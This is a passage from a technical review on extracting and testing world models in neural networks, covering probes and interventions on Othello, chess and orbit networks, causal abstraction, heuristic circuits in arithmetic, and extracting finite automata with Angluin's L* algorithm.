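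Preferring short descriptions makes sense if networks tend to learn simple functions. The theory in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* relies on this low-complexity bias, along with the choice of training tasks and architecture. Anyone who ranks extracted models by length makes a similar assumption. Li and colleagues make a comparable choice explicitly by fixing a class of simple readout functions in advance.

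One can also check whether a model's predictions agree with each other. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) does this for agents with an explicit world model, which encodes observations as internal states and predicts how actions change those states. Its score, latent rollout consistency, compares the internal state the model predicts several steps ahead with the state it infers once the observations arrive. The score does not use the true state of the environment.

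A low score reveals a real fault. TD-MPC2, an agent trained on images, scored near zero on two simple control tasks even though it could perform them. When the researchers removed its other trained parts and planned with the world model alone, its performance dropped sharply. A high score is less informative, because when a model collapses many situations into a few internal states, those states are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also test whether a probe can decode the simulator's true state, which requires a candidate.

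*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar position on world models that language models write as code. Its structural checks need no reference model, but they only describe a world model's shape and cannot show that it is wrong.

### Coarser states

In practice, analysts whose first candidate fails usually try another. Vafa and colleagues tried one suggested by the training objective. A network trained on next tokens might treat two states alike if they allow the same next tokens. This gives the next-token partition q:

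q(x) = q(x′) exactly when the same next tokens are legal in φ(x) and φ(x′)

On the walker's line, positions 2, 3 and 4 merge:

| Position | Legal next tokens | Class under q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, R | left end |
| 2, 3, 4 | L, stay, R | middle |
| 5 | L, stay | right end |

These classes do not form a smaller automaton, because the current class and the next token do not always determine the next class. If the walker is in the middle and the next token is R, it may stay in the middle or reach the right end. A network that continues to give correct probabilities must therefore keep more information than the class, even if it ignores some of that information when it learns a new task from a few examples.

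To test for this, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB, which measures how well the fine-tuned copies distinguish different states, into one part for pairs of states with the same legal next tokens and another for pairs with different ones. On the rescaled measure, a network that generalised purely from the partition of states by legal next tokens would score 0 on the first part, because its predictions for those pairs would always match.

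| Pre-trained network | Lattice, same | Lattice, different | Othello, same | Othello, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All ten gaps are in the predicted direction, and Vafa and colleagues report them as statistically significant. But the scores for "same" are far from 0, so the networks only partly merge these states.

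On the lattice, proximity is another possible explanation for the gap. Positions with the same legal tokens are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. A network that gave similar answers for nearby positions would therefore produce the same kind of gap without using the partition. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to compare positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3, since both pairs are one step apart but only 2 and 3 have the same legal tokens.

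Othello provided a second kind of evidence. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks to output the whole board after each move. The predicted boards were often wrong, yet they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that a network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the next moves. Some matches would happen by chance, because many tiles can change colour without affecting any legal move, so the fair comparison is with boards that have the same number of errors in random places.

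Whether such a board counts as a failure depends on the purpose. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes judging predicted chess positions by the sequences of moves they allow. With sequences of only one move, this standard would accept the wrong Othello boards. Longer sequences could expose the errors, just as two steps are enough to distinguish the walker's middle positions.

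### A different law

Liu and colleagues tried a candidate of another kind. They had partly blamed the orbit network's failure on its 7,000 bins per coordinate. To find out what a good map of space requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error of the best linear map followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

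By this rule, a map with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to be equally good. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, adding data improved the map less and less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved it greatly.

Networks trained on continuous coordinates without added noise often predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly off into space. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why the 2025 team found that bins worked better than continuous coordinates. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

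Liu and colleagues probed their Newtonian and Keplerian networks for both descriptions of the motion. The targets for the ellipse were the lengths of its two axes and a vector along the longer one. The table shows the best R² over all layers.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Each network encodes one description almost perfectly and the other fairly well. A score of 0.9 leaves 10 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.1 per cent for a score of 0.999. Still, an analyst who probed the network with 100 positions only for force would get 0.9 and might report a somewhat imprecise Newtonian model. They would find the better description only if they thought to probe for ellipses.

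In these data, the two descriptions also distinguish exactly the same states. Every planet orbits a sun of the same mass, so its position and velocity determine its ellipse, while the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel determine its velocity. The networks differ in which quantities are easy to read from their activations. A test of only whether two histories share a state could not distinguish these descriptions. The continuous version of the inductive bias probe could, because it also measures how similar two states are, and similar forces can act on two planets that follow very different ellipses.

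In a network trained on Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the analyst labels tiles black and white or "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, although both labellings describe the same boards. When a probe fails, the candidate may still have the right states but express them in the wrong coordinates.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding a second network, or an automatic search for formulas, to detect simple relationships in the activations, so that people wouldn't need to know what to look for.

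Researchers also dispute whether the original network had failed to represent forces at all. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They froze the pre-trained network and fitted a linear probe for force to the activations in one of its later layers. Across 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, the correlation fell to about 0.05. The planet's speed and distance from the sun became harder to decode from the neurons that changed most, but its mass did not.

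They conclude that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had, and blame data in which the sun always had the same mass. This explanation fits the 2025 experiment on our solar system, but not the larger one on force laws, which used suns of many masses. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe learned from 10,000 trajectories drawn from the varied pre-training data.

Their result weakens the claim that a poor map of space kept the network from representing force, but it is compatible with the failed inductive bias test. That test measures what the network generalises from when someone adapts it. An analyst may be able to read force from the frozen network with a linear probe even if force plays little part in how the adapted network generalises.

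### Many local rules

Perhaps the network follows no single law. Vafa and colleagues argue for this on the basis of their force experiment. They fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the strength of gravity in 9,000 systems with one planet and one sun, and added two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula, to its predictions on five samples of test points, which they call galaxies. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the sun's mass and r is the distance between them. The search returned these formulas instead:

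| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Formulas that change from one sample to the next more likely mean that no short formula fits the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample", but the five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. If the network applied different laws to different kinds of solar system, each draw would contain roughly the same mixture of systems, so this would not explain why the formulas change.

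The formulas support this reading. Planets in these data have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, so the formula for sample 2 is constant to about five decimal places. The formulas for samples 3 and 4 oscillate so quickly with the planet's mass that they are close to noise.

The search can find a law when there is one. As a control, Vafa and colleagues predicted each force from the two most similar true states in the training data, and the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned network followed no single simple law, but weak evidence that it followed several. One could test for several laws by grouping the systems by the mass of their sun, fitting a formula to each group and checking it on new systems from the same group.

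Internò and colleagues had only partial success extracting formulas from their frozen network. In the simplest one, gravity grows stronger with distance. The best one contains the correct 1/r² term but adds a sine term.

Better evidence for local rules comes from examining the inside of networks. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by a team that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examined an eight-layer transformer trained on random legal games. A heuristic here is a rule that depends on a small part of the board and is usually right. For example, when a player takes square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct the estimate.

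The team found similar rules for choosing moves. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces, and 1,036 patterns of pieces make some move legal. In three layers, neurons that each responded to patterns for a single move recognised 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that many rules contribute to each prediction.

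The team's best guess was that the network uses only a collection of independent rules, though they could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. Readers of the post questioned the distinction between rules and an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which might look like unrelated rules if they all ran at once, as they do within a layer of a network. This reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. Another noted that replaying a game move by move can take 60 sequential steps, while this network has only eight layers.

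A network that uses local rules can still have a world model. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research shows that the network first updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The local rules may be how the network computes the state map. If so, the board is still the right candidate for the states, and the rules explain how the network computes them and why it sometimes makes mistakes.

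The case for heuristics is stronger in arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, one neuron raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to properties of a single number, such as whether it is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they favour 158.

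For each of the four basic operations, the team selected the 3,200 neurons with the largest effect and matched 91 per cent of them to at least one type of heuristic. They then switched off all the neurons matched to one type. On prompts where that heuristic should apply, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other prompts. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

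Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. An analyst could therefore list every heuristic that applies to a prompt and still not know whether the model will answer it correctly.

This work depended on candidates too. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic after looking at plots of neuron activity, and assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic predicted. The neurons that matched no type had patterns the team could not clearly identify. They acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the models, and suggest developing a method that finds categories without human bias.

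## How to find the representation a network actually uses

Looking inside a network for its world model usually takes four steps, each of which can mislead. The analyst chooses a layer and a position in the sequence to examine, and chooses a quantity that the activations there might represent. They then train a probe to predict the quantity from those activations. Finally, they change the activations to see whether the output changes as it should.

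A network can build a representation in one layer and drop it in a later one. The last layer of a perfect walker network only has to distinguish the two ends of the line from the middle, because that determines all three probabilities. A probe on the last layer might therefore miss the full position even if earlier layers used it.

The quantity may be the wrong one even if the candidate's states are right, as the orbit networks showed.

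A probe that is too simple will miss a representation, while one that is too powerful may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. A control task guards against the second problem by testing whether the probe can also learn random labels. For the walker, we could assign each possible pair of final tokens a random label from 1 to 5.

Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network's activations still carry information about the input tokens, so the probe's score there measures how much it can get from the input alone. Only the trained network's improvement over that score is evidence of learning.

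Interventions can fail because the network holds the same information in several places. In a transformer, several layers may read and write the same world model, so Li and colleagues warn in their 2025 definition that an effective edit may have to change several of them.

### Othello in two sets of coordinates

The best-known use of this procedure is on Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as plain lists of moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with all four openings was still only 0.02 per cent.

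For each tile on the board, probes were trained to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, and others were small networks with one hidden layer. The table gives their error rates as percentages.

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained network | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
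| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes on the untrained network did much better, with an error close to 20 per cent, so an error of 20 per cent on the trained network is weak evidence that it learned to represent the board. The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but never below 25 per cent on the untrained one, so the probe was not working out the board by itself.

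The team then tested whether the network used this board. They took a partial game, chose one tile, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that tile changed to a different colour. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour after a single edit. They therefore repeated the edit in each successive layer, and got the best results when they started from the fourth. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, and counted the wrong moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits.

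In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach. The average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is strong evidence that the board affects the network's predictions, because those positions could not have appeared in its training data.

Li and colleagues wrongly concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each tile in the same network's games as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in its best layer. For black and white labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0 per cent and the best nonlinear probe 98.7 per cent.

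A little algebra explains the difference. Write m = 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and m = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Write t = 1 if Black is to move and t = −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

If the activations hold m and t separately, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot multiply them, as a nonlinear probe can. The linear probe for black and white can still identify the empty tiles, which make up about 53 per cent of the total. If it did that perfectly and guessed the colour of every occupied tile at random, it would score 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76 per cent. The real probes scored roughly the same, so they had recovered little more than which tiles were occupied, and occupancy is a linear function of the list of moves.

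With linear coordinates, the edit becomes a single addition:

x′ = x + α d

Here x is the activation vector in a layer, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen tile, and α sets the size of the change. Nanda and colleagues applied the edit in every layer and got an average of 0.10 errors when flipping colours, compared with 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no edit.

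The earlier edits had worked almost as well, at 0.12, even though they relied on black and white. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that the analyst has found the coordinates the network uses.

The better coordinates made it easier to see how the network computes the board. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an analyst can split a linear function of that total into each part's contribution. Nanda and colleagues traced the "empty" direction to attention heads in the first layer, which copy information from earlier tokens. When someone plays on a tile, these heads output a vector that points almost opposite to the tile's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as we would expect if the network classifies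 discs as "mine" or "yours".

The same network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. A linear probe detected these flips with an F1 score of up to 97 per cent, a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. A candidate model containing only the current board would omit this information about flips, although the network uses it.

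Even the board representation does not account for every prediction. For each stage of the game, Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer in which the probe read all 64 tiles correctly and the earliest in which the network's move predictions were all correct. From about move 30, the move predictions were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The test is strict, because the network might not need every tile, but looser versions showed the same trend. Editing the board representation in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. The team hypothesizes that the network has several circuits and that simpler ones suffice when few tiles are empty.

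### A chess board with little influence on the moves

Probes could also read the board from the 24 chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity attacked, but most of the networks seem to have made little use of the version the probes read. The probes were linear, worked on the last layer, and sorted each square into one of 13 classes, one for an empty square and one for each type of piece in each colour. Because a move takes two or three tokens, they read the board only after its final token. For half of the networks, the team trained the probe together with the network, which pushed the network to make the board readable, and for the rest it trained the probe afterwards on 50,000 games.

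If a network chose its moves using the board state recovered by the probe, moves that cause errors in the probe should also cause errors in the network. One of the attacks relied on this by having White play the legal move that made the probe's output least accurate. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this attack succeeded in 54 per cent of games, less often than when White played random moves.

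The illegal moves give more direct evidence. A network that misreads the board but follows the rules will play moves that are legal on the misread board. The table shows how often this happened during the attack on the probe, for the twelve networks trained on the moves actually played. All figures are percentages. Accuracy counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe labels as occupied, because late in a game a probe can score well just by recognising empty squares.

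| Training games | Accuracy, probe trained afterwards | Accuracy, probe trained together | Illegal moves legal on probed board, trained afterwards | Illegal moves legal on probed board, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 60 | 95 | 38.6 | 36.5 |
| 2 million random | 79 | 100 | 27.9 | 10.7 |
| 10 million random | 88 | 100 | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 75 | 97 | 30.5 | 25.8 |
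| 8 million chess engine | 89 | 100 | 18.1 | 3.4 |
| 16 million human | 92 | 100 | 19.3 | 2.3 |

In the networks trained on the three largest collections of games, at least four out of five illegal moves were also illegal on the probed board, so the probe had recovered the position more or less correctly even when the network produced an illegal move. The evidence is weaker for the small collections. In two networks trained on 500,000 high-quality games to predict all legal moves, more than half of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probed board.

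Training the probe together with the network made the board almost perfectly readable but did little to improve the moves. With 10 million random games, the look-ahead attack succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time against the network with a joint probe and 97.2 per cent against the one without. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the probe's error and the next-token error, which give the direction in which a small change to the last layer would most affect each error. The two gradients were almost at right angles in all 24 networks, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 is a right angle.

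This evidence is indirect, because the team did not edit the activations as the Othello researchers had. The last layer is also a poor place to look for a board that the network uses. By then the network only has to produce scores for the next token, and it may have used a board several layers earlier. In Othello, too, the nonlinear probe did worse in the last layer than in the one before. The results show that the board in the last layer is only weakly related to the moves. Editing the middle layers of the same networks would show whether an earlier board affects the moves more.

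### Matching a network to a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from a single quantity to an entire algorithm. The analyst writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and asks whether interventions on the network have the same effect as interventions on those variables. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which moves part of the activations from one run into another. For a walker network and an algorithm that keeps the position, it works like this:

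1. Run the network on a source history, such as R, R, R, R, which ends at position 5, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a base history, such as R, which ends at position 2.
3. At the chosen layer, replace the part of the activations thought to hold the position with the saved part, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the result with the algorithm's output after setting its position variable to 5. The network should now rule out R.

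The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

A variable rarely has its own set of neurons, so analysts first re-express the activations in new coordinates. They do this with an alignment map, an invertible function written here as κ:

h′ = κ⁻¹( κ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from κ(h_source) )

Here h_base and h_source are the activations from the two runs, and h′ goes back into the network. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map κ until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map.

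Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
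- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input produces unique activations, a complex enough map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables itself. It can then send any combination of swapped variables to activations that produce the required output.

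In practice, trained maps matched algorithms even to networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time. With a powerful nonlinear map, the interchange accuracy was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size.

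Linear maps gave much more sensible results. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that it too can contribute part of the solution.

One option is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if the analyst has grounds to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly. But the analyst can still choose the wrong coordinates. In the Othello network, an analyst who allowed only linear maps and described the pieces only as black or white would have wrongly concluded that the network was not using a representation of the board.

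Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work beyond that data. The accuracy of maps trained on one set of names fell sharply when they were tested on another. The maps still generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. The held-out inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that the algorithm should handle but a memorised map should not.

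If a map of a given complexity matches an algorithm to an untrained network as well as to a trained one, the match is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check almost every possible explanation. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

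In one study, researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour after everything else has been removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

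The small number of inputs partly explains why there are so many circuit readings. If a neuron takes a different value for each of four inputs, those values can be split into zeros and ones in several places, and each split defines a different gate. But larger networks had even more readings, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

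The number of explanations fell significantly as one network was trained to compute more logic gates at once, but levelled off after about four gates.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that any explanation that passes the relevant tests may be enough if the goal is only to predict or control the network. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would resolve the ambiguity, since one circuit may be only one neuron smaller than a completely different one. For extraction, it also matters how the explanations differ. Two circuits that carry the same variable in different neurons yield the same state map, so only someone who wants to edit the network has to choose between them. But if the circuits imply different intermediate variables, the analyst has two different world models.

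*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an explanation of how they work. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. If the two networks share a mechanism, a variant's activations should be no closer to those of the network it was made from than to those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is near 1 when the networks cannot be told apart in this way and near 0 when they can.

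Congruity was tested on networks whose mechanisms had been written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six mechanisms sorted the list and two relied on counting. Pairs of networks with the same mechanism scored high. Different sorting mechanisms had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting mechanisms.

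On the task of completing sentences with a name, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.73 and pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.92, while pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies of their circuits, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. An analyst could use the method to study a small model and apply the result to a large one. However, the method does not produce a world model, and an analyst must already know which parts of each network matter to make the variants.

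### When training does recover the hidden variables

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* proves that under certain conditions, the best representation for a network to learn is the set of variables that generated its data. In the theorem, the hidden state z is a list of d variables, each −1 or 1. The network's input is x = ψ(z), where ψ is an invertible function that may be very complicated. A task is any function of x that the network has to compute.

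Accuracy alone cannot identify z, because a network can scramble the hidden variables, undo the scrambling later and still give the right answers. The theorem therefore also assumes that the network solves its tasks with the simplest functions, meaning those with the lowest total degree. Every function of variables equal to −1 or 1 is a weighted sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. For example, z₁ has degree 1 and z₁z₂ + z₃ has degree 2. The total degree is the degree of the shared representation plus the degrees of the functions that turn it into answers.

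With a single task, a shared representation never lowers this total, so learning one has no advantage. With many tasks, the network computes the representation once and reuses it for each task, which lowers the total when the degree saved across all the tasks exceeds d².

The tasks also have to favour functions that are simple in terms of z. If they are a uniform sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the necessary information is equally good on average, since each makes some tasks easier and others harder. In the theorem, each task is a random function of degree at most k, where k is drawn at random from 1 to d and every value is possible. As the number of tasks grows, the representation with the lowest total degree recovers the hidden variables exactly, apart from their order and signs.

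A representation that is correct up to order and sign is easy to read, so the theorem gives some support to using only linear maps. In Othello, the rule for a legal move is simpler in terms of mine and yours than in terms of black and white, where it also depends on whose turn it is. A bias towards low degree would therefore favour mine and yours, which the network did learn, even though a programmer might well have stored the colours. An analyst choosing what to probe for could start with the coordinates in which the training task is simplest.

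The theorem's assumptions do not closely match the networks studied in this field. The theorem describes the best possible solution to an unlimited supply of tasks, not the solution that training finds. It requires some tasks whose answer is a single hidden variable, although the paper conjectures that this is often unnecessary. The result also depends on the network's design, because networks for which different functions are simple may learn different variables. For sequences, the hardest assumption to meet is that ψ is invertible, which allows only one observation per hidden state. In Othello, many move sequences lead to the same board, and a state map has to merge them.

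## How to build a finite-state model from a network's answers and hidden states

Automaton learning builds a state map by querying a network about many histories and merging those that can't be distinguished by its answers. The analyst supplies an alphabet (the list of possible tokens) and a question with a yes-or-no answer for every history, but doesn't have to list the states. The best-known procedure is L*, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes as working out the target's Myhill–Nerode classes step by step.

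For a walker network, the question could be whether a history is legal. To answer it, the analyst can again use a threshold, such as 0.01, on the probability the network gives each token. Applying the same threshold to the whole history would reject some legal histories. For example, a perfect network gives the legal history "R, stay, stay, stay, stay" a probability of 1/2 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.006.

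### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin introduced L* in 1987. A learner builds the automaton by making two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the teacher accepts a particular history. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a history on which the automaton is wrong.

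The problem is much easier when we can choose the questions. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of labelled examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such set. With both kinds of query, L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the original algorithm.

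The learner keeps its results in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a suffix, and each cell records whether the teacher accepts the history followed by the suffix. Histories with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the empty history as the only state and the empty suffix as the only column.
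2. Extend the history of every state by each token, and fill in the rows with membership queries.
3. If an extended history has a row that matches no existing state, make it a new state and return to step 2. Once every row matches a state, the table is closed.
4. Read an automaton off the table. A token leads from a state to whichever state has the same row as the extended history.
5. Propose this automaton in an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, find a suffix of it that separates two histories the table had merged, add that suffix and its own endings as columns, and return to step 2.

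Here is the complete run for the walker on five positions, with a teacher that always returns the shortest counterexample:

| Round | States in the proposed automaton | Counterexample | New columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | legal, dead end | R, L | L |
| 2 | position 1, positions 2–5, dead end | R, R, L, L | L, L |
| 3 | positions 1, 2 and 3–5, dead end | R, R, R, R, R | R, R and R |
| 4 | positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, dead end | none | none |

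In round 1, the learner has data on L only at the start, where the teacher rejects it, so its automaton treats L as illegal everywhere. The counterexample "R, L" corrects this. In round 2, the automaton merges positions 2 to 5 into one state, from which L always leads back to position 1. It therefore wrongly rejects "R, R, L, L". The suffix "L, L" is illegal after "R" but legal after "R, R", so adding it as a column separates positions 2 and 3.

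In round 3, positions 3 to 5 still share a state, and the automaton lets the walker go right for ever. The suffix "R, R" is legal after "R, R" but not after "R, R, R", which separates positions 3 and 4. Its ending, a single R, separates 4 and 5. The six states then have six different rows:

| History | Empty suffix | L | L, L | R | R, R | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | position 1 |
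| R | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | position 2 |
| R, R | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | position 3 |
| R, R, R | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | position 4 |
| R, R, R, R | yes | yes | yes | no | no | position 5 |
| L | no | no | no | no | no | dead end |

With the extended histories, the table has 19 rows and 95 cells. The last column here is the analyst's interpretation, since L* returns states without names, but L* determined the length of the line without being given it.

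The rule for accepting histories creates the dead end, because one improbable token rejects a history for good, whatever the network does afterwards. The dead end is therefore no evidence that the network represents illegal histories as a state.

### Finding counterexamples in hidden states

The analyst can answer a membership query by running the network, but answering an equivalence query would require checking infinitely many histories. Random testing is a weak substitute. On a line of 20 positions, for example, the shortest history that reveals the right-hand end is 20 R tokens in a row, one of about 3.5 billion sequences of that length.

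Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's internals to find counterexamples. A recurrent network updates a vector of numbers, its hidden state, after every token. The team divided the space of these vectors into regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one from L*:

1. Put all hidden vectors in one region.
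2. Run the L* automaton and the network side by side on short histories, and note which automaton state goes with each region.
3. If the network and the automaton disagree about a history, return it as a counterexample.
4. If one region goes with two automaton states, take a suffix that separates those states and run the network on the histories with the suffix added. If the automaton predicted any answer wrongly, return that history as a counterexample. If it was right every time, split the region with a small classifier and start the comparison again.
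5. If the search ends without a conflict, accept the automaton.

Suppose the histories "R, R" and "R, R, R" lead to the same region, but L* assigns them different states. The separating suffix is "R, R", so the analyst runs the network on four R tokens and on five. If the network accepts four and rejects five, the region was too large. If it accepts both, the network has not learned where the line ends, and the analyst has to change the L* automaton.

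The search can finish because it follows only the first vector to reach each region. Every counterexample it returns is a real disagreement with the network, so some actual input requires each state in the final automaton. But the search can miss disagreements, so agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. If the partition is very coarse, the search is likely to accept an automaton too early. Weiss and colleagues therefore made the first split much finer, cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differed most.

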